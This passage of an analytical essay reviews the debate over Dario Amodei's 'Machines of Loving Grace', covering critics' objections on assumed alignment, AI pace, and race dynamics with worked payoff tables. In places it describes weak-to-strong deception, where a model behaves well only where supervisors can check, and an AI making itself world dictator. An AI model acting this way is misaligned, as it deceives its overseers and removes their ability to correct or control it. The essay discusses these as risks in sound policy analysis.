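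He is less confident about poverty, because economies are complex and depend on what people decide. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where annual output per person is about $2,000, to China's current level in five to ten years. With no population growth, output per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so getting near China's level would take the full ten years.

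On peace and government, Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy, and he notes that propaganda and surveillance are both useful to autocrats. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI and offers the benefits of the technology to countries that join the coalition. Within democracies, he hopes AI could make courts more impartial and help people claim the public services they are entitled to.

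Amodei is least sure about work. He thinks people will still find meaning in relationships and difficult projects, even if an AI could do the projects better. For a while they will have jobs as well, because when AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent becomes more valuable and can grow to employ almost everyone. Eventually, he expects, AI will become so cheap and capable that this stops being true, and society will need a new way to organize the economy. A universal basic income might be a small part of it. He also imagines AI systems running a capitalist economy and giving out resources to humans, based on a judgment "ultimately derived from human values". That would require AI systems that reliably act on human values, but he doesn't discuss how to get them.

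### Where Amodei mentions misalignment or attaches a condition

The table follows the essay's order, with footnotes placed where they attach to the text. It includes general warnings about risk because some readers count them as references to misalignment.

| Place in the essay | What Amodei writes | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| First paragraph | Risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a good future, and most people underestimate them | AI risk in general |
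| Second paragraph | He describes a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right", and his account consists of guesses | The whole forecast |
| Reasons for silence | AI progress and many benefits seem inevitable "unless the risks derail everything" | AI risk in general |
| The case for hope | Many implications of powerful AI are "adversarial or dangerous" | AI risk in general |
| Footnote 2 | Some people will find the predictions "pretty tame", but society could hardly absorb faster change | Pace |
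| End of the introduction | Everything he says "could very easily be wrong" | The whole forecast |
| Timing | Powerful AI could come by 2026 or much later, and he treats even "if" as open | Arrival date |
| Constraints from humans | An aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, while an unaligned one brings back the subject of risks | Misalignment |
| Footnote 10 | AI will probably help build stronger AI, with less effect than readers might imagine | Pace |
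| Biology | The argument assumes his "core hypothesis about AI progress", and the list of cures will almost certainly prove wrong in its details | AI capability and science |
| Poverty | Success is "not guaranteed", and 20 percent growth is "not what happens by default" | Human effort |
| Government | The triumph of democracy is "perhaps not even likely", and freedom may gain an advantage "if we design and build AI in the right way" | Politics, and how people build AI |
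| Work | "Exploitative or dystopian directions" are possible, and people have to prevent them | The economy |
| Conclusion | The vision is "plausible if everything goes right with AI", and everyone, including AI companies, must help prevent the risks | The whole forecast |

Amodei uses the words "aligned" and "unaligned" once each, both in a sentence about why laws and customs would slow AI down. An aligned AI would respect them, he writes, adding in parentheses, "and if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks". He doesn't say how developers would make a powerful AI aligned, or how likely they are to succeed.

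However, Amodei's forecast depends on alignment in two ways. A misaligned AI might never work on curing cancer. It would also have no reason to wait for a regulator's permission, so the moderate pace he expects depends partly on AI obeying the rules. He put this more bluntly on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November, saying that an AI that made itself dictator of the world could get around some human obstacles, though the complexity of the physical world would still slow it down. He said people who want an AI "that doesn't destroy humanity" must accept one that follows human laws, even inefficient ones.

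Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models, and Anthropic pursues it largely for safety. In the essay, Amodei recommends it to neuroscientists as a way to understand the brain, and to courts as a way to check an AI for hidden bias. He doesn't mention that developers might use it to catch a misaligned model.

Both footnotes in the table are about speed. In the second, Amodei argues that AI will keep getting smarter quickly, but that limits other than intelligence will eventually restrict what it can achieve. This makes sense for cancer research, where cells take time to grow no matter how clever the experimenter is. But the argument has little bearing on whether people could still correct a system that keeps getting smarter, which was Altman's worry about self-improvement in 2015. In the footnote on "tame" predictions, Amodei says that tame is good for society, so he may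 be describing the pace he expects, the pace he would like, or both.

Most of the other conditions concern science, politics or the amount of effort people make. Amodei writes "if everything goes right" near the beginning and again near the end. The phrase covers alignment along with everything else, and he doesn't say how likely that is. Yet he calls the biology forecast "my basic prediction". A reader could take the essay as a prediction of what will follow once powerful AI exists, or as a picture of what could follow if people had already dealt with the dangers. In January 2026, Amodei described it in the second way, more plainly than he had in 2024, as a dream of a civilization in which "the risks had been addressed".

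## October 2024: the objection that the essay assumes alignment is solved

In the week after "Machines of Loving Grace" appeared, several people who study or write about AI risk objected that Amodei's forecast depends on AI systems that do what people want, but he hadn't said how anyone would build them. *AI #86*, an issue of the weekly newsletter that Zvi Mowshowitz publishes under the name thezvi, includes many of these reactions, along with replies from people who liked the essay.

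Mowshowitz called the problem "assuming the can opener", after a joke about an economist stranded with canned food and no tools, who begins his solution with "assume a can opener". He liked the essay and thought it fine to imagine the upside "as long as one keeps track of what is happening". But he said Amodei makes two large assumptions. The first is that people have solved alignment and stayed in control, and the second is that the world stays fairly normal for five years or more after powerful AI arrives. Mowshowitz expected neither to happen by default.

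The critics didn't all mean the same thing, and a good reply to one of them often leaves another unanswered.

### Habryka's nuclear light show

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for discussing AI risk, compared the essay to a plan for using nuclear explosions that can be given any shape. People could use such explosions to put on light shows, cut things precisely and fly planes, but nobody knows how to shape them, and building a bigger bomb doesn't help. "Building the nuke is not the hard part, it's controlling the explosion", he wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Habryka thought Amodei was in effect forecasting enormous progress in controlling AI, and Habryka couldn't see where it would come from. The physicist Max Tegmark made the same point while arguing against a race for AI dominance.

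The comparison works because it separates how powerful a technology is from how well people can direct it. Amodei's tenfold speedup in biology is an estimate of power, meaning how fast research could go if millions of brilliant AI systems worked on it. The estimate doesn't cover whether the systems would do that work.

Habryka's nuclear analogy is unfair in one respect. People can do very little to shape a nuclear blast, but by 2024 millions were getting useful and mostly obedient work out of language models. Mowshowitz also thought Habryka had taken the analogy too far, though he agreed with the point behind it. They and Amodei's defenders mainly disagree about whether the methods that control current models will keep working once models are smarter than the people checking them. Research on "weak-to-strong deception", mentioned in the same newsletter, already gave some reason to doubt that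 they will. In this kind of deception, a strong model behaves well in areas its weaker supervisor understands and misbehaves in areas the supervisor doesn't, where the supervisor can't recognize bad answers and so can't correct them.

Critics also found support for the objection in Anthropic's own documents. A few days after the essay came out, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous its abilities are. The policy described safeguards for the third level of danger in some detail but still had none for the fourth. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that Anthropic couldn't think of any that would be good enough.

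Later statements from inside the company haven't resolved the objection. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in *Import AI 431* that he was optimistic about aligning AI but that "success isn't certain" (Clark, 2025). Fortune (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Superintelligence would be more capable than what Amodei calls powerful AI, so a company could lack a plan for controlling superintelligence and still manage powerful AI. But Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, so the company would soon need a plan for superintelligence too.

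Habryka's objection therefore stands only as a criticism of the forecast's value, since it doesn't show that alignment will fail. Readers can't use Amodei's estimates to judge how likely the good outcome is, because most of the uncertainty lies in the part he left out.

### Which kind of alignment?

Mowshowitz also complained that the can opener was "magical". Amodei never describes how people control the AI, so the control can work differently in different parts of the essay. This complaint gets less attention than the first but may be more damaging.

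The text supports his point. When Amodei discusses what might slow AI down, he says an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws. When he discusses international conflict, he says AI can help both the "good guys" and the "bad guys", so it presumably obeys whoever runs it. He then imagines everyone having a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, and says dictators would be powerless to block it. But an AI that helps citizens overthrow a dictator is breaking that dictator's laws. In the economy he sketches at the end, AI systems distribute resources according to their own judgment of what to reward in people, rather than by obeying an owner or following the law.

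A rule covering all four cases might have the AI obey its owner within the law, and obey the law unless the government is illegitimate. But somebody would then have to decide which governments are legitimate, which is much of what the political part of the essay is supposed to be about. Mowshowitz found this part the strangest for that reason. Amodei assumes that humans remain in control, then asks whether the result will be democratic or authoritarian, although how humans keep control may well determine who rules. For example, if alignment turns out to mean that an AI does whatever its developer says, a government that takes over the developer also controls the AI.

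Even someone certain that alignment researchers would succeed would need to know what exactly they had achieved before predicting the effect on democracy. The objection weakens the medical forecasts much less, since almost any AI that people can direct would help cure cancer if asked. It mainly weakens the sections on government and work, which are also the ones Amodei was least confident about.

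Mowshowitz also noticed that the more concrete Amodei's examples became, the more the AI seemed to be an ordinary tool, despite Amodei's definition of it. The cryptographer Paul Crowley found it odd to be asked to imagine a million Nobel laureates in one data center, thinking at 100 times human speed, and then to suppose that nothing out of science fiction happens.

### Prediction or aspiration

Mowshowitz also worried that readers would come away seeing the essay as "a baseline scenario of sorts". Amodei's defense is that he repeatedly makes what he describes conditional on everything going right. In the conclusion he goes further and writes, "I don't know if this world is realistic". But he also says of his predictions, "I mean them earnestly and sincerely", which is hard to do without thinking them at least fairly realistic.

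The argument over what kind of essay this is began with Amodei's footnote on "tame" predictions. In it, he called tameness good for society and told anyone who found his forecast tame to "touch grass", internet slang for going outside and regaining some perspective. Matthew Barnett, who researches the future of AI, replied that people should say what they think is true and likely, whether or not society is ready to hear it. He assumed that Amodei was being honest, but thought that some of his figures, such as those for economic growth, were probably too low. If the essay actually described what Amodei wanted, Barnett thought it misleading to call its contents predictions.

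A commenter using the name Kurt Ographien answered that the essay was explicitly normative. On this reading, Amodei describes a good future and makes it tame because he thinks tameness would help make it good.

That isn't quite right either. The essay can't be explicitly normative at the footnote Ographien was defending, because the footnote is attached to a sentence that begins "My predictions". But the introduction promises a sketch of a world in which everything goes right, which is an odd way to describe a forecast. Mowshowitz thought either kind of essay would have been reasonable if Amodei had made clear which one he was writing. He read it as a prediction of how fast things could go, and saw no sign that Amodei hoped they wouldn't go faster.

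An Anthropic employee, speaking personally on the forum that Habryka runs, tried to combine the two readings. The employee suggested that much faster change might be possible, but that most people probably don't want it, so something tamer is likely. This position is coherent, but it makes people's preferences part of the forecast, and Amodei would have needed to explain how those preferences would hold back the companies and governments racing to build AI. Another commenter guessed that at least a fifth and maybe half of Anthropic's first 150 employees would themselves have found the forecast tame, and thought Amodei might therefore have been using the footnote to signal to serious people outside the company that he was one of them.

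Ajeya Cotra, who was then working on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, read the essay more generously, as a lower bound on what people could achieve with AI if they removed the biggest dangers. She contrasted it with a less tame account by the researcher Carl Shulman. Barnett's complaint about low figures doesn't apply to a lower bound, since the true number can be higher, but Habryka's still does, because the bound holds only if someone has already removed the dangers.

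Some readers also disputed the bound. The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress, because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws hold things back more than Amodei believes. The writer T. Greer doubted that new technology would turn into economic growth within five to ten years. Mowshowitz thought people who say this haven't absorbed what powerful AI means.

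Mowshowitz didn't point to any reader who had mistaken the best case for a baseline. But people who think about AI forecasts for a living read the essay and couldn't agree on whether it was a forecast. A busy official or a casual reader could easily miss the condition, and Amodei could have prevented that with a sentence giving his own odds.

### Five to ten years at the same level

On Habryka's forum, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made a different criticism of the essay. Amodei seems to imagine that for five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, there will be about a million AI systems that are a bit smarter than the smartest people and perhaps 100 times faster. Greenblatt saw no argument for why progress would stop there. AI systems might soon become far smarter, faster and more numerous. If Amodei thought that people would deliberately hold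 AI back, Greenblatt wanted him to say so.

Greenblatt expected much faster growth than Amodei had described. If AI surpassed the best human experts in 2027, and whoever was in charge then went as fast as possible, he expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. It would have to double about every three months for eight years and would reach roughly a million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so most of the industry would have to be in space. Amodei's dream scenario for poor countries, with economic growth of 20 percent a year, would multiply their output by about four over eight years.

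Greenblatt also thought nanotechnology might make computers more than a million times as efficient. Amodei lists the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information among the physical limits on AI. But another participant calculated that this limit would allow about ten million times the efficiency of the A100, a chip that many AI companies were using, so it wouldn't constrain AI for a long time. Nobody in the discussion showed that engineers could get anywhere near the limit within ten years.

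Greenblatt's forecast is extreme, but his objection requires only that AI keep improving at roughly its recent pace.

Amodei did give some argument, in a footnote on self-improvement that appeals to diminishing returns to intelligence. Someone on the forum quoted it in reply to Greenblatt but disagreed with it, asking how anyone could be confident that there was no way around the obstacles when AI would put more thought into them than civilization has ever put into anything. Another participant drew on Amodei's own claim that the great discoveries in biology matter so much because they cut through complexity and missing data. If intelligence can produce such tools in biology, the participant argued, it might also produce them elsewhere, and nanotechnology or humanlike robots could then speed up the experiments that were supposed to be the bottleneck.

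In any case, the footnote is about the *effects* of AI. It gives no reason to expect that the intelligence itself will level off.

If AI stayed slightly above human level for a decade, alignment researchers could work out how to control systems of that level and spend years looking for mistakes. If it keeps improving, they have to solve the problem again for each stronger generation, with less time and less ability to check the results. Amodei assumes the problem is solved, and by leaving out what happens as AI gets smarter, he also makes it look smaller than it is.

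The other possible defense is that people, or the AI systems themselves, would choose to go slowly. When the Anthropic employee suggested that most people wouldn't want such fast change, Greenblatt replied that holding back such a valuable and militarily useful technology would take unprecedented international coordination. He could imagine a US-led coalition imposing a slowdown on everyone else, but he didn't think most readers would realize that the essay was set in a world where something like that had happened. Another participant asked how a slowdown fit with Amodei's statement that powerful market forces drive AI forward and make its development seem inevitable.

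The employee agreed with Greenblatt that a coordinated slowdown was unlikely until one country or coalition had a big enough lead to enforce it alone, but thought such a lead reasonably likely. The employee then listed several ways the decade could stay as tame as the essay has it:

- The methods that align a roughly human-level system might not extend to much smarter ones, and an aligned AI would refuse to design a successor it couldn't vouch for.
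- AI advisers might tell governments to settle some hard philosophical questions before doing anything drastic.
- One country could gain a secure lead, and its politicians might simply not want upheaval.
- Experiments, zoning rules and regulations could be slow enough that a law-abiding AI couldn't speed them up much.

These are plausible stories, but Amodei doesn't tell any of the first three. The employee conceded that he should have made the conditions clearer. The employee first gave odds of 30 to 40 percent that technologies like nanotechnology and vast solar collectors around the sun would exist within the essay's five to ten years, given powerful AI built much as it is today. On reflection, the employee revised the forecast to a 50 to 60 percent chance of uploaded minds and a civilization using energy on an astronomical scale within a decade of the first powerful AI. So even a sympathetic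 employee thought the tamer decade Amodei described was, if anything, slightly less likely than not.

### Critch's defense and his odds

Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of extinction from AI, was much harsher, calling Amodei "another Sam Altman figure, another Icarus". Shapira accused him of arguing for rapid progress while treating alignment as "almost a footnote", and of distracting people from the "rotten assumption" that alignment can happen on the same timeline as new capabilities.

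Shapira was right about the proportions, since the essay is very long and gives alignment only one sentence and a parenthesis. The point about timing is also fair. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, which would have left researchers about two years to finish the work that the essay takes for granted. The accusation of distraction is weaker because it concerns Amodei's motives or his effect on readers, and Shapira offered no evidence about either. Someone who wanted to distract people from the risks would be unlikely to begin by calling them the only thing standing between humanity and a good future. Mowshowitz found the reaction understandable but thought that Shapira, like Habryka, had taken it too far.

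Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who is himself quite worried about the risks, replied to Shapira that Altman and Amodei were very different and that the essay wasn't a distraction. He thought it answered a question that people building AI need to ask, "What future are we fighting for?", and that a shared answer would help them work together. He granted that the essay was "not optimal reading for a person writing laws about AI", but said lawmakers weren't its most important audience.

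This is a good reason for the essay to exist, since AI developers who have no common goal may find it harder to cooperate on anything, including safety. It is less convincing as an account of Amodei's intended audience. He avoided science-fiction language because it puts off "most people", and he wanted a vision that would rally people in general. The Anthropic employee, unlike Critch, described the audience as people who hadn't yet thought much about radical futures. Those readers are less likely than AI developers to notice that Amodei has assumed away the hardest part. The complacency charge is also partly about decision-makers, so Critch's remark about lawmakers concedes much of the critics' case.

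Critch also gave numbers. He was 97 percent sure that the problem of controlling AI isn't intractable, and he put the chance that nobody solves it at 25 percent. Mowshowitz took the second figure to apply only if the problem is tractable. On that reading, the chance of a solution is

0.97 × 0.75 = 0.7275,

or about 73 percent. The remaining 27 percent consists of 3 percent in which the problem is intractable and about 24 percent in which people could have solved it but didn't. Critch's wording also allows for a simpler reading, in which 25 percent is the whole chance of failure and 75 percent the chance of success. It makes little difference. One of the essay's warmest defenders thought that the world had at least a one in four chance of not meeting its central condition.

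Mowshowitz accepted the 75 percent as reasonable but rejected the 97. Critch had referred readers to the arguments of Nora Belrose, a researcher who is optimistic about controlling AI. Mowshowitz had read many of them and mostly disagreed, but he said that even someone who mostly agreed couldn't become that confident. He added that Anthropic was much less certain, since its stated view was that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. If the chance that the problem is tractable were 70 percent instead of 97, the same calculation would give about 53 percent.

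He also thought the chain was missing a step. Even when developers know how to control an AI, someone has to apply that knowledge well while competitors hurry. If that step failed 31 percent of the time or more, Critch's 73 percent would fall to about one half or less.

Critch's figure covers alignment but not the pace of change. Someone who accepted both his figure and the Anthropic employee's revised odds of a much stranger decade would give the essay's calm, well-controlled future only about a 29 to 36 percent chance. This is a rough estimate based on two people's guesses, and a faster future could be better than the one Amodei describes. Still, the estimate supports Mowshowitz on the baseline, because the future in the essay isn't the expected outcome even by the essay's defenders' own numbers.

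### Pace's word search

Ben Pace, who works on the same forum as Habryka, was more interested in what Anthropic had published elsewhere than in what the essay left out. He thought Amodei had made this essay understandable to a much wider public than any comparable writing from Anthropic on the danger of extinction. An essay about benefits might be harmless if the same people had written equally well about that danger.

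To support this, Pace reported searching Anthropic's website and Amodei's own and finding no use of "extinction", "disempower" or "disempowerment". "Existential" and "existentially" appeared three times: in a description of another organization's work, a label in a research paper, and the company's paper on Constitutional AI, its method for training a model to follow written principles. Anthropic usually wrote about "catastrophic" risk instead. He objected that most readers would take this to include events many orders of magnitude less serious than the end of humanity, such as $100 million in damage.

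He noted that OpenAI had been more direct. Its page on Superalignment, a research program for controlling superintelligence, mentioned extinction and human disempowerment in the second paragraph, and a post by Altman linked to an article titled "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined". When another participant praised Amodei for sharing his thinking more openly than Altman, Pace replied that their writing was about equally filtered, though Amodei was the stronger thinker and had written a more detailed essay.

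A word count is crude evidence, because a company can take extinction seriously and call it something else. Pace also admitted that he hadn't listened to Amodei's podcast interviews, where Amodei might have spoken more plainly. One participant offered an innocent explanation, that public messages have to be very simple because readers lose the nuances and opponents exploit them. Pace answered that this might explain one essay but not everything a company had published.

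The best reply came from a participant who pointed to the extinction statement Amodei signed in May 2023 and to his Senate testimony that July. He had told the senators to take the subject seriously even though it "might sound like science fiction".

But the written testimony doesn't contain the word "extinction" either. Amodei had signed a one-sentence statement about preventing extinction, but in the testimony he described it as a statement that these risks are "a challenge humanity should not neglect". He also advised the senators to approach the long-term risks indirectly, by dealing with nearer ones that would "serve as practice for them". A senator who read only the testimony would have learned that Amodei saw some danger to humanity, but not how seriously he took it or that it called for any action of its own. Pace had claimed that nothing Amodei had written about the worst dangers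 was as vivid or as easy to read as his essay on the benefits, and the testimony does little to rebut that. It does show that Amodei had raised the subject, which Pace hadn't denied.

Pace doubted that an equally thorough and readable account of the dangers would follow. One appeared fifteen months later in "The Adolescence of Technology", which Fortune (2026) described as a 20,000-word warning about AI's imminent risks. The complaint about vocabulary persisted, with Mowshowitz objecting in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei still wrote about "autonomy" where he could have written "AI takeover" or "everyone dies".

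## Late 2024 to early 2025: the objection that the essay encourages a race

Most of "Machines of Loving Grace" describes what AI could do, but in the part on peace and government, Amodei also recommends a policy. Several critics thought governments would make a catastrophe more likely by following it. This objection goes further than the complaint that he took alignment for granted, because if the critics are right, his advice leaves researchers less time to solve alignment.

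The policy is the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly", and denying or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal than fighting "a superior foe".

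Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up that year, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whom Amodei mentions, argued around that time that liberal democracy had no serious rival left.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied within a week in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He read "scaling quickly" as code for racing to build AGI, by which he means AI that can do essentially every mental task at least as well as people. He argued that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety to win.

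Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. In a suicide race, both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

He argued, in part, that AGI seemed to be getting closer. Ten years earlier, most researchers had thought anything like GPT-4 was decades away, and by late 2024 the Metaculus forecast for a weak form of AGI was 2027. He wrote that AI developers had built thinking machines without understanding the brain, just as engineers had found it easier to build flying machines than mechanical birds.

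Tegmark also argued that control was lagging behind. He said most alignment work trained language models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things, and compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He expected the first AGI to combine language models with long-term memory, code and other tools, and thought research on controlling such hybrids barely existed.

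Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling a hybrid AGI. He said he wouldn't believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner's AGI to be under control. That is a good argument against keeping safety methods secret, but it doesn't show that no methods exist. Several readers replied with outlines of plans. Tegmark objected that one of them contained no proofs and no numerical limits on the risk, which was also true of every other plan for AGI at the time.

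### Tool AI

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He would allow any tool that met national safety standards and prohibit the rest, much as regulators treat drugs and aircraft. Low-risk tools would face little or no regulation, while companies would have to quantify the risk of the most dangerous ones. He noted that jet engines must fail less than 0.0001 percent of the time per hour, and that a nuclear reactor's chance of a meltdown must be below 0.0001 percent per year. Because an uncontrollable AGI could do so much harm, the rules would cover its development as well as its release. Companies would have a strong incentive to solve the control problem, since they couldn't sell AGI until they had solved it.

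He thought this could start without a treaty. Neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a domestic company to build something that removes it from power, so each would adopt standards to protect itself. Once both had, they would have reason to harmonize their rules and press other countries to follow.

Commenters found several weaknesses in this plan. Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable, so "build only tool AI" comes close to saying "build AI safely" without explaining how. One reader asked how to classify o1-preview, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Nobody could give a numerical guarantee for that model, so Tegmark's rule might ban products people already used. Another reader pointed out that someone could ask a harmless assistant to write code for a harmful system. Tegmark replied that sensible standards would presumably ban completely unrestricted assistants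 too, and that companies should have to prove their products safe.

Enforcement may be the hardest part. One commenter expected better chips and algorithms to make dangerous AI possible in small data centers within ten years, then on home servers, then on ordinary computers. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, including one another's secret military ones.

Tegmark and Amodei also disagree about what the world would give up by waiting for AGI. Tegmark thinks tool AI can provide almost everything people want from AI, and that AGI would add little for now. But Amodei's biology forecast depends on AI that does a biologist's whole job. If he is right about that, many people whom AGI could have saved would die during the couple of decades Tegmark is willing to wait.

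### When racing pays

A small example with invented numbers helps to show what the argument depends on. Suppose there are two rival powers, and each values the possible outcomes as follows. A lead in AI that it controls is worth 1, and a lead that its rival controls is worth 0. Loss of control is worth −1 to both. An agreement not to build AGI is worth 0.4 to each, since both still get the benefits of tool AI. Each side wins half the races, and p is the chance that a race ends in loss of control. Racing is then worth

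(1 − p) × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p.

Racing is worth more than the agreement's 0.4 only if p, the chance that nobody solves the control problem, is below about 7 percent. So Tegmark only needs to show that a race is moderately dangerous, not that it would be suicidal. At Critch's figure of 25 percent, racing is worth 0.125, less than a third of the value of the agreement.

The result also depends on how much the agreement is worth. If tool AI provides most of what people want and the agreement is worth 0.5 or more, racing is never the better choice. If the agreement is worth only 0.1, racing is the better choice up to a risk of about 27 percent.

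The main reply to Tegmark is that an agreement may not be an available option. One commenter argued that if the US is confident China will race regardless, racing could be the best US strategy even if an AI takeover is highly likely. This holds under the same invented payoffs.

| What the rival does | Value of racing | Value of not racing | Racing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an agreement if one is made, and races otherwise | 0.5 − 1.5p | 0.4 | p is below 7% |
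| Holds back whatever happens | 1 − 2p | 0.4 | p is below 30% |
| Races whatever happens, and is safe if left to race alone | 0.5 − 1.5p | 0 | p is below 33% |
| Races whatever happens, with the same risk p if left alone | 0.5 − 1.5p | −p | p is below 100% |

In the last case, a country gains no safety by staying out, because its rival is just as likely to lose control. This would be true even if the catastrophe were ten times worse, since the country faces the same chance of it either way. Holding back makes sense only if it lowers the risk, for example because a rival with no competitor close behind takes more care.

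Tegmark answered that each government would hold back out of self-interest, whether or not the other had promised to. The table supports this only if the risk is above 30 percent and each government expects the other to hold back. Between 7 and 30 percent, both sides do better with an agreement than with a race, but each could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Another commenter similarly argued that either country could set standards for consumer products while pursuing AGI in a military program. Tegmark's plan therefore requires either inspections that both sides trust or a shared belief that AGI is very likely to be uncontrollable.

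Even someone who would race without an agreement should work hard to get one. In the last row with a risk of 90 percent, racing is worth only 0.05 more than staying out, while an agreement would be worth 1.25 more than racing. A government that treats an agreement as impossible without seriously trying for one could lose a great deal, and publishing a plan for superiority over the other side is a poor way to begin talks.

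### Changing the odds, and what the rival does about it

A defender of the entente strategy would object to the assumption that each side wins half the races, because denying chips to rivals is meant to improve the democracies' odds. If the democracies win nine times out of ten, racing is worth 0.9 − 1.9p to them, which is better than an agreement if the risk p is below about 26 percent. A large lead might also reduce the risk, because the leader could slow down and stay ahead.

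When Amodei proposes the strategy, he mentions using the lead for military strength and bargaining, but not for caution. His company, Anthropic, made the safety argument later, in *2028* (2026): in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months, and thought this would also improve the prospects for safety talks with China. *2028* objects that the word "race" suggests a finish line, though it uses the word several times.

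But the weaker side can also choose how to respond. If it has a one in ten chance of winning, racing is worth at most 0.1 to it, so it should want a way out. Amodei expects it to accept the coalition's offer. Haydn Belfield, who researches AI and international security, argued in a post quoted on thezvi that a government in that position might instead turn to "escalatory threats", such as sanctions, cyberattacks or blockades. He compared the strategy to sending the Chinese Communist Party a long-term plan for containment and regime change, then asking it please not to do anything about it, though he admitted this was a caricature. A blockade is a realistic worry because factories in Taiwan, which China claims, make most of the world's advanced chips.

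Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, agreed with Belfield. He accused Anthropic and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had called for a similar race, of "warmongering rhetoric" that was naive about geopolitics and counterproductive. "Warmongering" is too strong for Amodei, who hoped that rivals would give in without a fight and offered them the benefits of AI if they did. But Belfield's objection doesn't depend on Amodei's intentions. Rival leaders could read Amodei's published plan, and leaders who believe that a rival will soon be permanently stronger have a reason to act before that happens.

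Some of Tegmark's commenters also doubted that democracy would benefit if democratic countries won the race. A government that controlled such powerful AI might no longer need its citizens' consent, and one commenter worried that the US would then remain a democracy only as long as its president wanted it to.

### Export controls and the Paris summit

Over the next few months, Amodei publicly argued for the part of the strategy concerning chips. He and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wrote an op-ed calling for stronger export controls, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones, at least in some respects, and at lower cost. Many people concluded that the controls had failed.

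In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025, Amodei (2025) argued that the controls mattered more than ever. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, he argued, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He wanted competition as well as controls, writing that companies in the democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". He also called the controls "existentially important", using a word that Pace had found almost nowhere on Anthropic's website.

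Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, warned that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently. Anthropic replied in 2026 that researchers also need chips to discover such efficiencies. But it estimated that American models were then "at least several months" ahead, and it blamed the small lead on gaps in the controls and on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Whatever the reason, the democracies didn't yet have the wide lead that would make the strategy safer.

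Jordan Schneider, who hosts a podcast on China and technology, asked Amodei how rapid AI progress might translate into national power. Amodei began his answer with "Machines of Loving Grace". In *ChinaTalk*, Schneider (2025) also listed among their topics whether export controls conflicted with the belief that AI would benefit people everywhere.

A week later, governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Many civil society groups were disappointed that leaders preferred to talk about accelerating AI, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, urged countries not to sign the final declaration. Amodei, whom Tegmark had accused of promoting a suicide race, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Both the institute and Amodei complained that governments weren't worried enough.

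In his statement, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that "time is short" and asked for "greater focus and urgency". He expected AI equivalent to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Four months earlier he had acknowledged that it could take much longer. He told the *Hard Fork* podcast that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those at the conference were "going to look like fools" (quoted in Reece, 2025).

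### Urgency about which danger?

The Paris statement was not complacent in tone. It was under 700 words long, but Amodei wrote more about misalignment in it than in all of "Machines of Loving Grace". He cited a report by nearly 100 experts that discussed loss of control, and Anthropic's own evidence that models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals even after seemingly harmless training.

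But he put first the need for democracies to lead, and he proposed stronger measures against authoritarian rivals than against loss of control. He had just spent a month arguing for tight limits on what those rivals could buy. To address loss of control, he asked governments to make companies disclose their safety plans and to help measure the risks, including through outside evaluators. Disclosure and testing are useful, but neither would necessarily slow a leading company down. He didn't repeat his 2023 remark to senators that safety tests might have to slow AI down.

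A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that Amodei simply fears permanent dictatorship more than loss of control. Another replied that the two sides might not disagree about dictatorship at all, because AI can entrench a dictator only if humans keep control of it:

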